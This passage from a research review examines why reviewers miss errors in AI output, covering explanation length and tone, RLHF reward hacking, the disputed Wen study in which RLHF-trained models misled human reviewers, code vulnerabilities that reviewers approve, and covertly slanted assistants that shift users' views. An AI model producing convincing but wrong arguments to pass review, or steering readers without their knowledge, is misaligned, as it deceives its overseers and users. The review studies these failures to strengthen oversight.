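But workers marked factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%).

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested length separately from tone. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. The questions came from school and professional exams or trivia quizzes. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, got between 50% and 63% of the questions right.

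People who read the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their confidence ratings was about 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right from wrong much better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection, these AUCs correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the people and 1.0 for the models. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

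A second experiment compared answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short explanations (24 to 34 words), and no explanation beyond a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted answers with short explanations more than those with none, and answers with long explanations most. But long explanations didn't help them spot mistakes (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none), and a statistical test gave moderate evidence that the two didn't differ.

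Longer explanations raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so a reviewer who rejects everything below a fixed level of confidence would catch fewer errors and raise fewer false alarms. In signal detection terms, length shifted the threshold without changing sensitivity. People searching pictures show much the same shift when targets are rare, but longer explanations can cause it even when half the answers are wrong.

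These people had little else to judge by. Most lacked expertise in the exam subjects, and those who saw trivia questions were told not to look up the answers. On the exam questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Many of the wrong answers were therefore not ones these readers could see were wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about trust than about overlooked mistakes.

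It also suggests that relying on tone can be reasonable. People trusted answers less when the model wrote that it wasn't sure, and more when it wrote that it was. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In those ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though their own answers to the exam questions were no better. A confident tone misleads people mainly when the model also uses it for guesses.

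Reviewers' confidence in their verdicts may not help much in finding what they missed. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments with and without logical fallacies. Fallacies affected their ratings of a comment's logic much more than their confidence in those ratings. Rechecking only the verdicts that reviewers felt unsure about could therefore leave many mistakes in place.

### Programmers and physicians

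People miss errors even when they have the expertise or the tools to find them. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers, mostly students, pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A person had written one answer in each pair and ChatGPT the other. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. The participants could run the code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow itself, and everyone tested code from at least one answer. They still missed wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time.

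The participants had 20 minutes in all and got through about five questions each, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. Kabir and colleagues found that they often missed errors when checking meant running a program or reading long documentation. When asked about specific misses, seven of the 12 said that the explanations had seemed logical and thorough, or the solutions complete and easy to read. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, but familiarity with a topic was not statistically significantly related to missing the error. People aren't always right about the causes of their own mistakes, and 12 participants are too few to rule out an effect of expertise.

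The participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so mistaking it for a person's work can explain only some of the misses. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 35% of pairs, and 77% of those answers were wrong.

The 39% figure is rough because the test included only five wrong answers. The test also used the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, when 52% of its answers to a larger set of 517 such questions contained errors. Errors that frequent give programmers good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers may check less as models improve and errors become rarer.

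Physicians did worse when reviewing replies to patients. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the physicians left the errors in an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

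Some of these physicians edited the draft and still left the error in. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, between 35% and 45% of physicians sent a given faulty draft without any edits, which is at most nine of the 20. At least 13 left the error in each faulty draft, so at least four physicians per draft changed something else. A physician who rewrites a greeting has read part of the message, but may be attending to its style and not to whether the advice is right.

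Biro and colleagues judged the physicians by the messages they sent, so a physician who noticed an error but left it in because it seemed harmless was counted as having missed it. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors. If errors are rarer in ordinary work, the low-prevalence effect could make physicians miss a larger share of them.

A newer study from Dartmouth College measured the burden of correcting such drafts, covering more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). The drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing by the physician. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist who worked on the study, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors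 Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that errors and unneeded detail in the drafts can create extra work. Heavy editing could mean that physicians catch many errors, or that the drafts contain many. The amount of editing doesn't show what share of errors physicians miss, so it can't be used to update Biro's two-thirds.

### When ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could train a model to give more confident or longer answers because raters overrate them. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If people consistently overrate some feature, the reward model can learn to overrate it too, and training will produce more of it.

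Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness correlated strongly with people's overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This could mean that raters like an assertive tone or that better answers tend to be more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals did. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other tested models with similar quality scores. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

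Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained models on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, which contained people's choices between long answers to general questions, RLHF raised reward scores and increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared only answers of similar length, 98% of the gain in reward disappeared. In the other two sets, which used website votes and model-generated preferences, 47% and 73% of the gain disappeared.

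They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models imitating human raters, so the comparison doesn't show what people would have chosen. The model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens per answer, so the judges weren't simply picking the longest text.

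The ordinary WebGPT reward model predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than a coin toss. Apparently, much of what the model had learned from human choices was that longer answers tend to win. Longer answers can also be more informative, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake.

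*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied misleading language directly. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating. In a test set about shopping, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and statements that were true but misleading. The rise in both ratings and misleading language doesn't by itself show that people became worse at noticing errors. Testing that would require people to judge wrong answers from before and after training.

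### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues ran such a test with passage questions from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. For each, they took a model trained to imitate good examples and trained it further with RLHF. The reviewers didn't know which version had written what they were judging.

All three training rewards approximated human judgment. One version of the question-answering model was scored by a model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. Another was scored by a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed a problem's two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. Reviewers' verdicts later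 correlated more strongly with the two-test rule (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49).

The reviewers were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. They earned more for correct verdicts. A typical passage for the readers was about 5,000 tokens long, or 16 minutes of reading, so in three minutes they could read only about a fifth of it. For the rest, they had to search for key words or trust the model's argument.

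The table gives the miss rate and the share of all verdicts that were mistaken.

| Task and reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after | Change (percentage points) | Mistaken verdicts before | Mistaken verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

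The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in Wen and colleagues' summary are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers missed 59% more of the wrong answers and 62% more of the wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, more than half of all their verdicts were wrong after RLHF, which is worse than chance.

Reviewers' overall approval rate also rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. Wen and colleagues compared miss rates only on problems that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Otherwise the RLHF-trained model might have looked more misleading just because its remaining mistakes were on harder problems.

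Judging from the outputs and the reviewers' comments, the trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the simple tests that reviewers wrote. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the models were trained with RLHF, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Less effort doesn't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

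After RLHF, reviewers also more often said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer on the passage questions. The payment scheme discouraged them from choosing 50%, so their stated confidence isn't a true probability, but the same scheme applied before and after RLHF.

### Chandna and colleagues' objections

Wen and colleagues describe their procedure as standard RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. While rerunning the code for the experiment, which they had planned to build on, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, to about 98% of the questions. The model was evidently not choosing its answers by reading the passages.

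Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing text. During RLHF, the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full passages, and it judged that the cut version lacked the information needed to answer 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o can misjudge individual cases, but so little of each passage was left that the general conclusion is hard to doubt.

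The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't check the argument against the text. The main model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognize it. Training could still reward arguments that sounded convincing. Wen and colleagues mention neither restriction in their paper.

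Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups, the questions with the general reward. They gave both models the full passages, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer main model that accepts longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the instructions. With these changes, RLHF raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, that share had stayed near 50% while the reward score climbed.

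The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also ran the new model and instructions with the passages cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that restoring the full passages produced most of the gain. But the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell didn't return, so cutting the passages wasn't enough to cause it. That pattern may also have depended on the older model or instructions, which Chandna and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test separately.

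Their evidence is weaker for programming. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense programs that people struggle to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't fix this setup, but would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect in programming.

They also didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. They measured whether RLHF made the model's answers more accurate, but not whether it made the remaining wrong answers harder for people to catch. They reason that a model is unlikely to learn to fool people if it hasn't first learned to fool the reward model. That is plausible, but a more accurate model could still write more convincing arguments when it is wrong.

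Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said the reward model without the passage was meant to simulate human raters, who often have no time to check a long text. They said they never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for doing so. They also said that common training software cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still cut them. They stand by their claim that the models learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

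The reply is partly convincing. A rater with three minutes for a 16-minute passage has to take much of an argument on trust. But that rater can look up a quotation or search for a name, and Wen and colleagues' reviewers had the full passage. A reward model that never sees the text is a much weaker judge. Developers can also avoid the problem by giving the models the whole text, as the repair did. The question-answering result is best read as a test of what happens when a model trains against a judge that can't check its claims. It doesn't show how much ordinary RLHF raises the miss rate.

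This dispute doesn't affect the measurements of the reviewers. Given 3 to 10 minutes, they accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs before RLHF and between 48% and 70% afterwards. They were experienced readers and programmers with a financial incentive to be right. Most of the wrong answers to the passage questions could also be identified from the passages, since the answer key came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit.

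Chandna and colleagues dispute the cause of the increase. They agree that training a model on human feedback gives it an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on the judgments of paid raters. In the repaired setup, 28% of the model's answers were still wrong, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test how many of those a human reviewer would have caught.

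## Vulnerabilities in code that reviewers read and approve

Programmers who review code mostly check whether it does what it should. Code with a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, often passes this check because the flaw appears only with input that an honest user wouldn't send. A reviewer who doesn't think of such input can read and understand every line and still approve the code.

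Tests often miss vulnerabilities for the same reason. Programmers can write a test for each thing a program has to do, but listing everything it has to refuse is much harder. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a result from BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. Attackers could exploit roughly half of the programs that worked correctly.

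### A profile update that trusts the sender

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional engineers work with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, on programming tasks of their choice. One task was to build an endpoint, an address on a server that accepts requests from an app, where users could update their profiles. Each request contained a user ID, a display name and a short biography. In simplified form, the code might look like this:

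```
data = request.json
profile = profiles.find(data["user_id"])
profile.update(data["display_name"], data["bio"])
return success
```

The code reads the request, finds the profile with that ID, and replaces the name and biography. A reviewer who compares it with the task will find nothing missing. If user 123 tests it by changing their own biography, the test passes. A stricter reviewer might ask for checks that the ID is a number and that the biography isn't too long, but those checks wouldn't fix the fault.

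A reviewer can find the fault by asking who chose the user ID, because the sender can put any number there. If user 123 signs in and sends a request with the ID 124, the server changes user 124's profile. Requiring people to sign in doesn't prevent this, because user 123 has signed in. The code lacks an authorization check, which would confirm that the signed-in user may change that profile.

The repair is to take the ID from the session, the server's own record of who has signed in:

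```
profile = profiles.find(session["user_id"])
```

The server now ignores any ID in the request. If administrators need to edit other people's profiles, the request has to contain an ID, and the server must check that the sender has permission to change that profile. A test for the fault would sign in as user 123, send the ID 124 and confirm that user 124's profile hasn't changed.

One engineer (P10 in Bappy and colleagues' paper) immediately spotted this fault in the model's code. The task's example request included a user ID, which may have nudged both the model and the engineers toward the insecure design.

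A reviewer who sees only these four lines can't be certain the fault is real, because other code might check the ID first. The reviewer has to look for that check or ask about it. A reviewer who simply assumes the check exists can easily miss the vulnerability.

### How many vulnerabilities reviewers find

In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application with seven known ones. None found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between developers probably came from how readily they reported a suspicion. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation that describes the 30 reviews, adds that overall effectiveness was low and varied widely. Neither experience nor education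 predicted how well a reviewer did.

Those developers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested what happens when reviewers don't know. They asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' vacations. The invitation didn't mention security.

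Each reviewer saw code with one of two vulnerabilities. In one version, the code inserted an employee ID from the user directly into a database command, so an attacker could type text that the database would treat as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, is described in textbooks. In the other version, the code accepted a quantity from the user without checking its range, so the user could benefit by entering a negative number. For instance, subtracting −5 days from a vacation balance adds five days. The reviewers could see everything they needed to recognize either flaw.

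After the first review, Braz and colleagues told all the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without describing it, and invited those who hadn't found it to look again.

| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found in first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

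In the first review, reviewers therefore missed SQL injection 35% of the time and the unchecked quantity 79% of the time. The detection rate for SQL injection was about three times as high as for the unchecked quantity. Braz and colleagues describe SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio.

After the warning, 46% of the people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked quantity did. Everyone who looked again had received the warning, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the warning from the effect of a second look. Nobody found an ordinary bug in the same code on the second look, which suggests that extra time alone wouldn't have helped much. But people searching for a vulnerability had little reason to report an ordinary bug.

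### Accepting code from an AI assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) studied people writing code rather than reviewing someone else's. The experiment is still partly about review, because anyone who uses an assistant's answer has to decide whether to accept it. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 to work without one. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. The instructions described the problems as security-related, and everyone could search the web.

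On four of the five problems analyzed, people with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often than people without it. One problem was to write a function that opens files only if they are in a given folder. Only 12% of the people with the assistant solved it securely, compared with 29% of those without it.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Across all five problems, the effect of having the assistant was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). On the database problem, Perry and colleagues write that 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it produced code open to SQL injection. But their results table classes 21% of the solutions from those without it as insecure. In a group of 14, this is the difference between one person and three, and with three the gap would no longer be statistically significant. *Using AI Assistants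 in Software Development* (2024) also cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers working in C made only 10% more security bugs with an assistant.

Perry and colleagues' results on confidence are more relevant to review. On every problem, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure solutions trusted it more than people who wrote secure ones, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the file problem. Trust may have led people to check less, or people who knew more about security may have both trusted the assistant less and written safer code.

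In one session, the assistant wrote insecure code for signing a message, and the code also lacked a line it needed to run. The participant did a reasonable functional review, working out from the error messages what was missing and writing tests to check that the code worked. When the tests passed, the participant submitted the code with the vulnerability still in it.

The engineers Bappy and colleagues observed in 2025 and 2026 used a much newer model and had more professional experience. They had also just spent about half an hour answering questions about their work, including how they handled security. None mentioned security in their first instructions to the model, and only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. P10 found the fault in the profile endpoint by reading the code. After finishing a different task, fixing a file-upload function, P12 asked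 the model whether any security concerns remained. Its answer included the risk of attackers flooding the server with requests, which P12 admitted not having thought of.

Asking a model to review code it has just written takes little effort and can often reveal flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models identified 70 of 89 of their own provably vulnerable programs when asked for a security review. All 89 programs were vulnerable, so the test did not measure how often models flag safe code.

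Bappy and colleagues' result is better evidence about the engineers' habits than about how often they detect a flaw. Twelve of the 14 either didn't review their code for security or were satisfied with code that still had unaddressed vulnerabilities. Two in 14 isn't a detection rate like those of Braz and colleagues, because the engineers weren't all looking at the same flaw. Only six did the endpoint task, and Bappy and colleagues don't report how many of the six endpoints had the fault that P10 found.

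Few controlled experiments have measured how many vulnerabilities people catch in AI-written code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment on "fake fixes", repairs that pass the visible tests but leave a vulnerability in place. Participants will repair vulnerable programs with and without a model's help, and hidden security tests will check the results. In a pilot, eight PhD students submitted a total of two fake fixes when working by hand and none when using a model. The researchers expect the opposite in the main study, but with 16 submissions in each condition, the pilot difference could easily be chance.

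### Missing knowledge, little effort or not thinking of security

A reviewer might miss a vulnerability because they don't know that kind of flaw, barely read the code, or read it carefully but with other problems in mind. Training would help with the first cause, and a reminder to look for vulnerabilities would help with the last.

The evidence that reviewers don't think of security is strong. Thirteen reviewers found the SQL injection only after the warning, so they evidently knew enough to recognize it. When asked why they had missed it at first, most said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. A few said they had noticed the problem in the first review but weren't confident that it was real. They had made a decision error, like the radiologists who looked at a nodule for a long time and didn't report it.

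*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners, first asking what kinds of problems they look for when they review code. Only nine mentioned security. Once the survey brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. Some of the 111 may do so and not have thought to mention it, but the gap is too large to take their answers at face value. Comments on real code are consistent with the lower figure. Braz and colleagues cite research by di Biase and colleagues on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, where only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

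Bappy and colleagues argue that lack of knowledge doesn't explain why the engineers didn't ask the model for secure code, since some of them had described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. The argument is convincing for the instructions they wrote but less so for what they missed in the finished code, because someone can name a type of vulnerability without being able to recognize an example.

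A lack of knowledge matters more for some flaws than others. After the warning, forgetting about security could no longer explain a miss, yet 15 people still didn't find the SQL injection, and the reason they gave most often was a lack of knowledge or experience. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that telling reviewers to focus on security greatly raised detection, but that most of those who still missed an outdated method of protecting passwords blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs on the database problem, compared with 7% for people with it.

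A programmer can work for ten years without learning about a particular attack, so knowledge can matter even though years of experience didn't predict success in the reviews of the web application or in Bappy and colleagues' sessions. P10 had about two years of experience and recognized a fault that more senior engineers missed. In Braz and colleagues' statistical model of the first review, people who thought about vulnerabilities when writing code and people who reviewed code often were the most likely to find the vulnerability. Having taken a security course made no clear difference once the model accounted for these habits.

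It is less clear why reviewers missed the unchecked quantity. Those who never found it mentioned a lack of attention ten times, a focus on other aspects of the code nine times, and a lack of knowledge or experience six times. Another eight comments came from people who had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. People may find it easier to admit to inattention than to ignorance, so these counts probably understate how much a lack of knowledge mattered. The flaw also has no well-known attack pattern to remind reviewers of it.

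Lack of effort explains fewer of the misses in these experiments. Braz and colleagues had included the ordinary bug partly to identify careless reviewers, and 76 of the 146 found it. If carelessness explained most misses, reviewers who found the bug should also have found the vulnerability much more often, but the researchers detected no significant relationship between finding one and finding the other. However, they had excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review, so the experiment can't show how many vulnerabilities get through in ordinary work because nobody read the code properly.

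One study suggests that developers review code at least as carefully when they think a model wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones from person to person. The practitioners spent longer looking at labeled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex. Their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as in unlabeled code, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers had inserted faults but didn't count how many people found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

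People may behave differently when nobody is recording their eye movements. An engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study said in an interview, "If it runs and tests pass, I usually just commit it." Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the code. Looking at tests is a sensible way to check that code works, but it won't reveal a vulnerability the tests don't cover.

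In the warning experiment, reviewers who were reminded found nearly half of the missed SQL injections but only about one in eight of the missed unchecked quantities. Research on AI-written code also suggests that warnings help only partly. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts reduced developers' use of insecure code from ChatGPT, while Biolo and colleagues emphasize that over-reliance persists even with explicit warnings. Both can be true if warnings help some developers and not others.

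### Small samples and unfamiliar code

Reviewers in these studies had never seen the code before, which could have raised the miss rate. The samples were also small, which makes the estimates less precise but doesn't by itself bias them upward. The study with two successes in 14 sessions gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 43%. The experiment with 146 reviewers is more precise. Its intervals for the miss rate in the first review are about 25% to 46% for SQL injection and 67% to 87% for the unchecked quantity.

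The small number of vulnerabilities is a bigger problem than the small number of people. Braz and colleagues tested two vulnerabilities, which had miss rates of 35% and 79%, and a third might have any miss rate. Averaging the two rates wouldn't give a miss rate for vulnerabilities in general.

A more serious objection is that the reviewers didn't know the code, which Braz and colleagues wrote for their experiment so that no reviewer would have an advantage. A developer who works on a project every day knows where its data comes from and which checks happen elsewhere. Developers also have more at stake in their own projects, which Braz and colleagues acknowledge could make them more attentive. An engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study said he was satisfied with his result for research purposes but wouldn't be in his job.

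Other features of the experiments probably made vulnerabilities easier to find than in ordinary work. The code was short and self-contained, whereas real changes can be much larger and spread across many files. The reviewers had volunteered, and every piece of code contained a vulnerability, although reviewers didn't know this at first. Braz and Bacchelli's respondents said security problems that arise from interactions between parts of the code were hard to spot, and the experiment didn't include any of these. It isn't clear whether all these differences together make the measured miss rates too high or too low.

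The objection is also weaker for AI-written code, because reviewing unfamiliar code is a normal part of working with an AI assistant. Developers may know the surrounding project well, but they didn't write the new code and may be seeing it for the first time.

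## Slanted content that readers do not notice

Slant in prose can be as easy to miss as a vulnerability in code. An answer can push the reader toward one conclusion through what it stresses or leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Slant in one answer, bias across answers

Some slant is visible in a single answer. A model might give three advantages of a policy and one drawback, call one party's plan a "reform" and the other's a "scheme", or recommend a brand without mentioning that the company paid for the recommendation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) counts undisclosed brand favoritism and ideological framing presented as neutral among the "dark patterns" of language models, designs that steer users without their knowledge. A reader can find most of this slant by checking whether the answer treats the alternatives evenly, but that check won't reveal the payment.

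Other bias becomes visible only when someone compares the answers to matched prompts, which are identical except for a detail such as the user's name, gender or dialect. Broderick (2026) reports one example in *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice*. In the invented example in the table below, Daniel and Danielle ask for help negotiating pay for the same job, where similar workers earn between $85,000 and $105,000.

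| Advice | To Daniel | To Danielle | Would a reviewer object to either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening figure | $102,000 | $95,000 | No, both are within the range |
| If the employer refuses | Repeat the figure and mention other offers | Ask for a pay review in six months | No, both are common tactics |
| Tone | Firm | Warm and flexible | No, both can work |

A reviewer who reads only Danielle's answer has nothing to report, because the bias exists only in the pair.

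Even the pair of answers doesn't prove a slant, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the suggested figure has a standard deviation of $5,000 from one run to the next. The gap between two answers then has a standard deviation of about $7,100 (5,000 × √2), so a $7,000 gap could easily be chance. If the average gap were still $7,000 after 100 pairs, its standard error would be about $710, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

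Finding this kind of bias therefore depends more on the design of the test than on careful reading. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used matched texts and found that models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Laypeople can recognize such bias once someone has assembled the evidence. In *GLEaN* (2026), participants saw information about an image generator's bias in one of two formats, and both groups judged the bias substantial.

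### Opinionated writing assistants

Most experiments on slant measure only whether it changes people's minds, but a few also test whether people notice it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About 1,000 of them had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. The slant was plain enough that independent raters judged 86% of its full-sentence suggestions to support the intended side.

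Few of the writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. The assistant also shifted writers' opinions, by 0.22 standard deviations when it favored social media and 0.19 in the other direction when it was critical. In a later survey, 45% of people whose assistant favored social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who had written without an assistant.

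The 10% and 30% are imperfect measures of detection, because someone could notice that the suggestions were one-sided and still find them reasonable. Nobody in the experiment used a balanced assistant, so there is no false alarm rate to compare these figures with.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. People's attitudes moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale toward the position the assistant's suggestions favored (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words shifted. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced" (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), so at most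 about a quarter noticed the slant.

In the first experiment, another group read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and their opinions changed less than those of people who wrote with the assistant. Reviewers reading a stored transcript are more like the group that read the list, so slanted text may influence them less, though that doesn't mean they are more likely to notice it.

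In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant would be biased and told others immediately afterwards. "Nothing helped," the co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But this result is about protecting people's opinions, and a warning could still help a reviewer spot slant.

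Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Across three experiments, 616 people classified pictures of tissue samples, most of them with help from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. People warned about AI errors followed fewer of the bad suggestions and were less likely to keep making the same mistakes later without the AI. But in the third experiment, people with both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people working alone. The right answer depended on which color of cell was more common in the picture, so participants who doubted the AI could check its answer. Readers can't check an essay on the death penalty this way, which may be why warnings helped less there.

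### Partisan models

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

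When asked directly whether the model was biased, 54% of the people who had used a partisan model said "likely yes" or "definitely yes". Guessing at random between yes and no would give 50%, which is within the 95% interval of 47% to 61% (about 187 people), so the apparent improvement over the result for the writing assistants may not mean that people detected bias better. Fisher and colleagues left out of their analysis how many people thought the neutral model was biased, so the 54% doesn't show how well people could tell the partisan models from the neutral one.

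Noticing the bias made no statistically significant difference to its influence, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people could recognize when an AI tailored its advice to their situation and still not resist it. A reviewer may therefore notice a slant and still be swayed by it.

The transcripts help explain why the bias was hard to see. The models used similar persuasion techniques but framed the budget differently. The conservative model stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed equity and vulnerable residents. A mayor could legitimately consider all of these, so to see the bias, a reader has to notice which ones the model neglects. Even the neutral model moved members of both parties toward the liberal side on topics that liberals usually support, so it is an unreliable standard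 for judging slant.

### Advertisements inside answers

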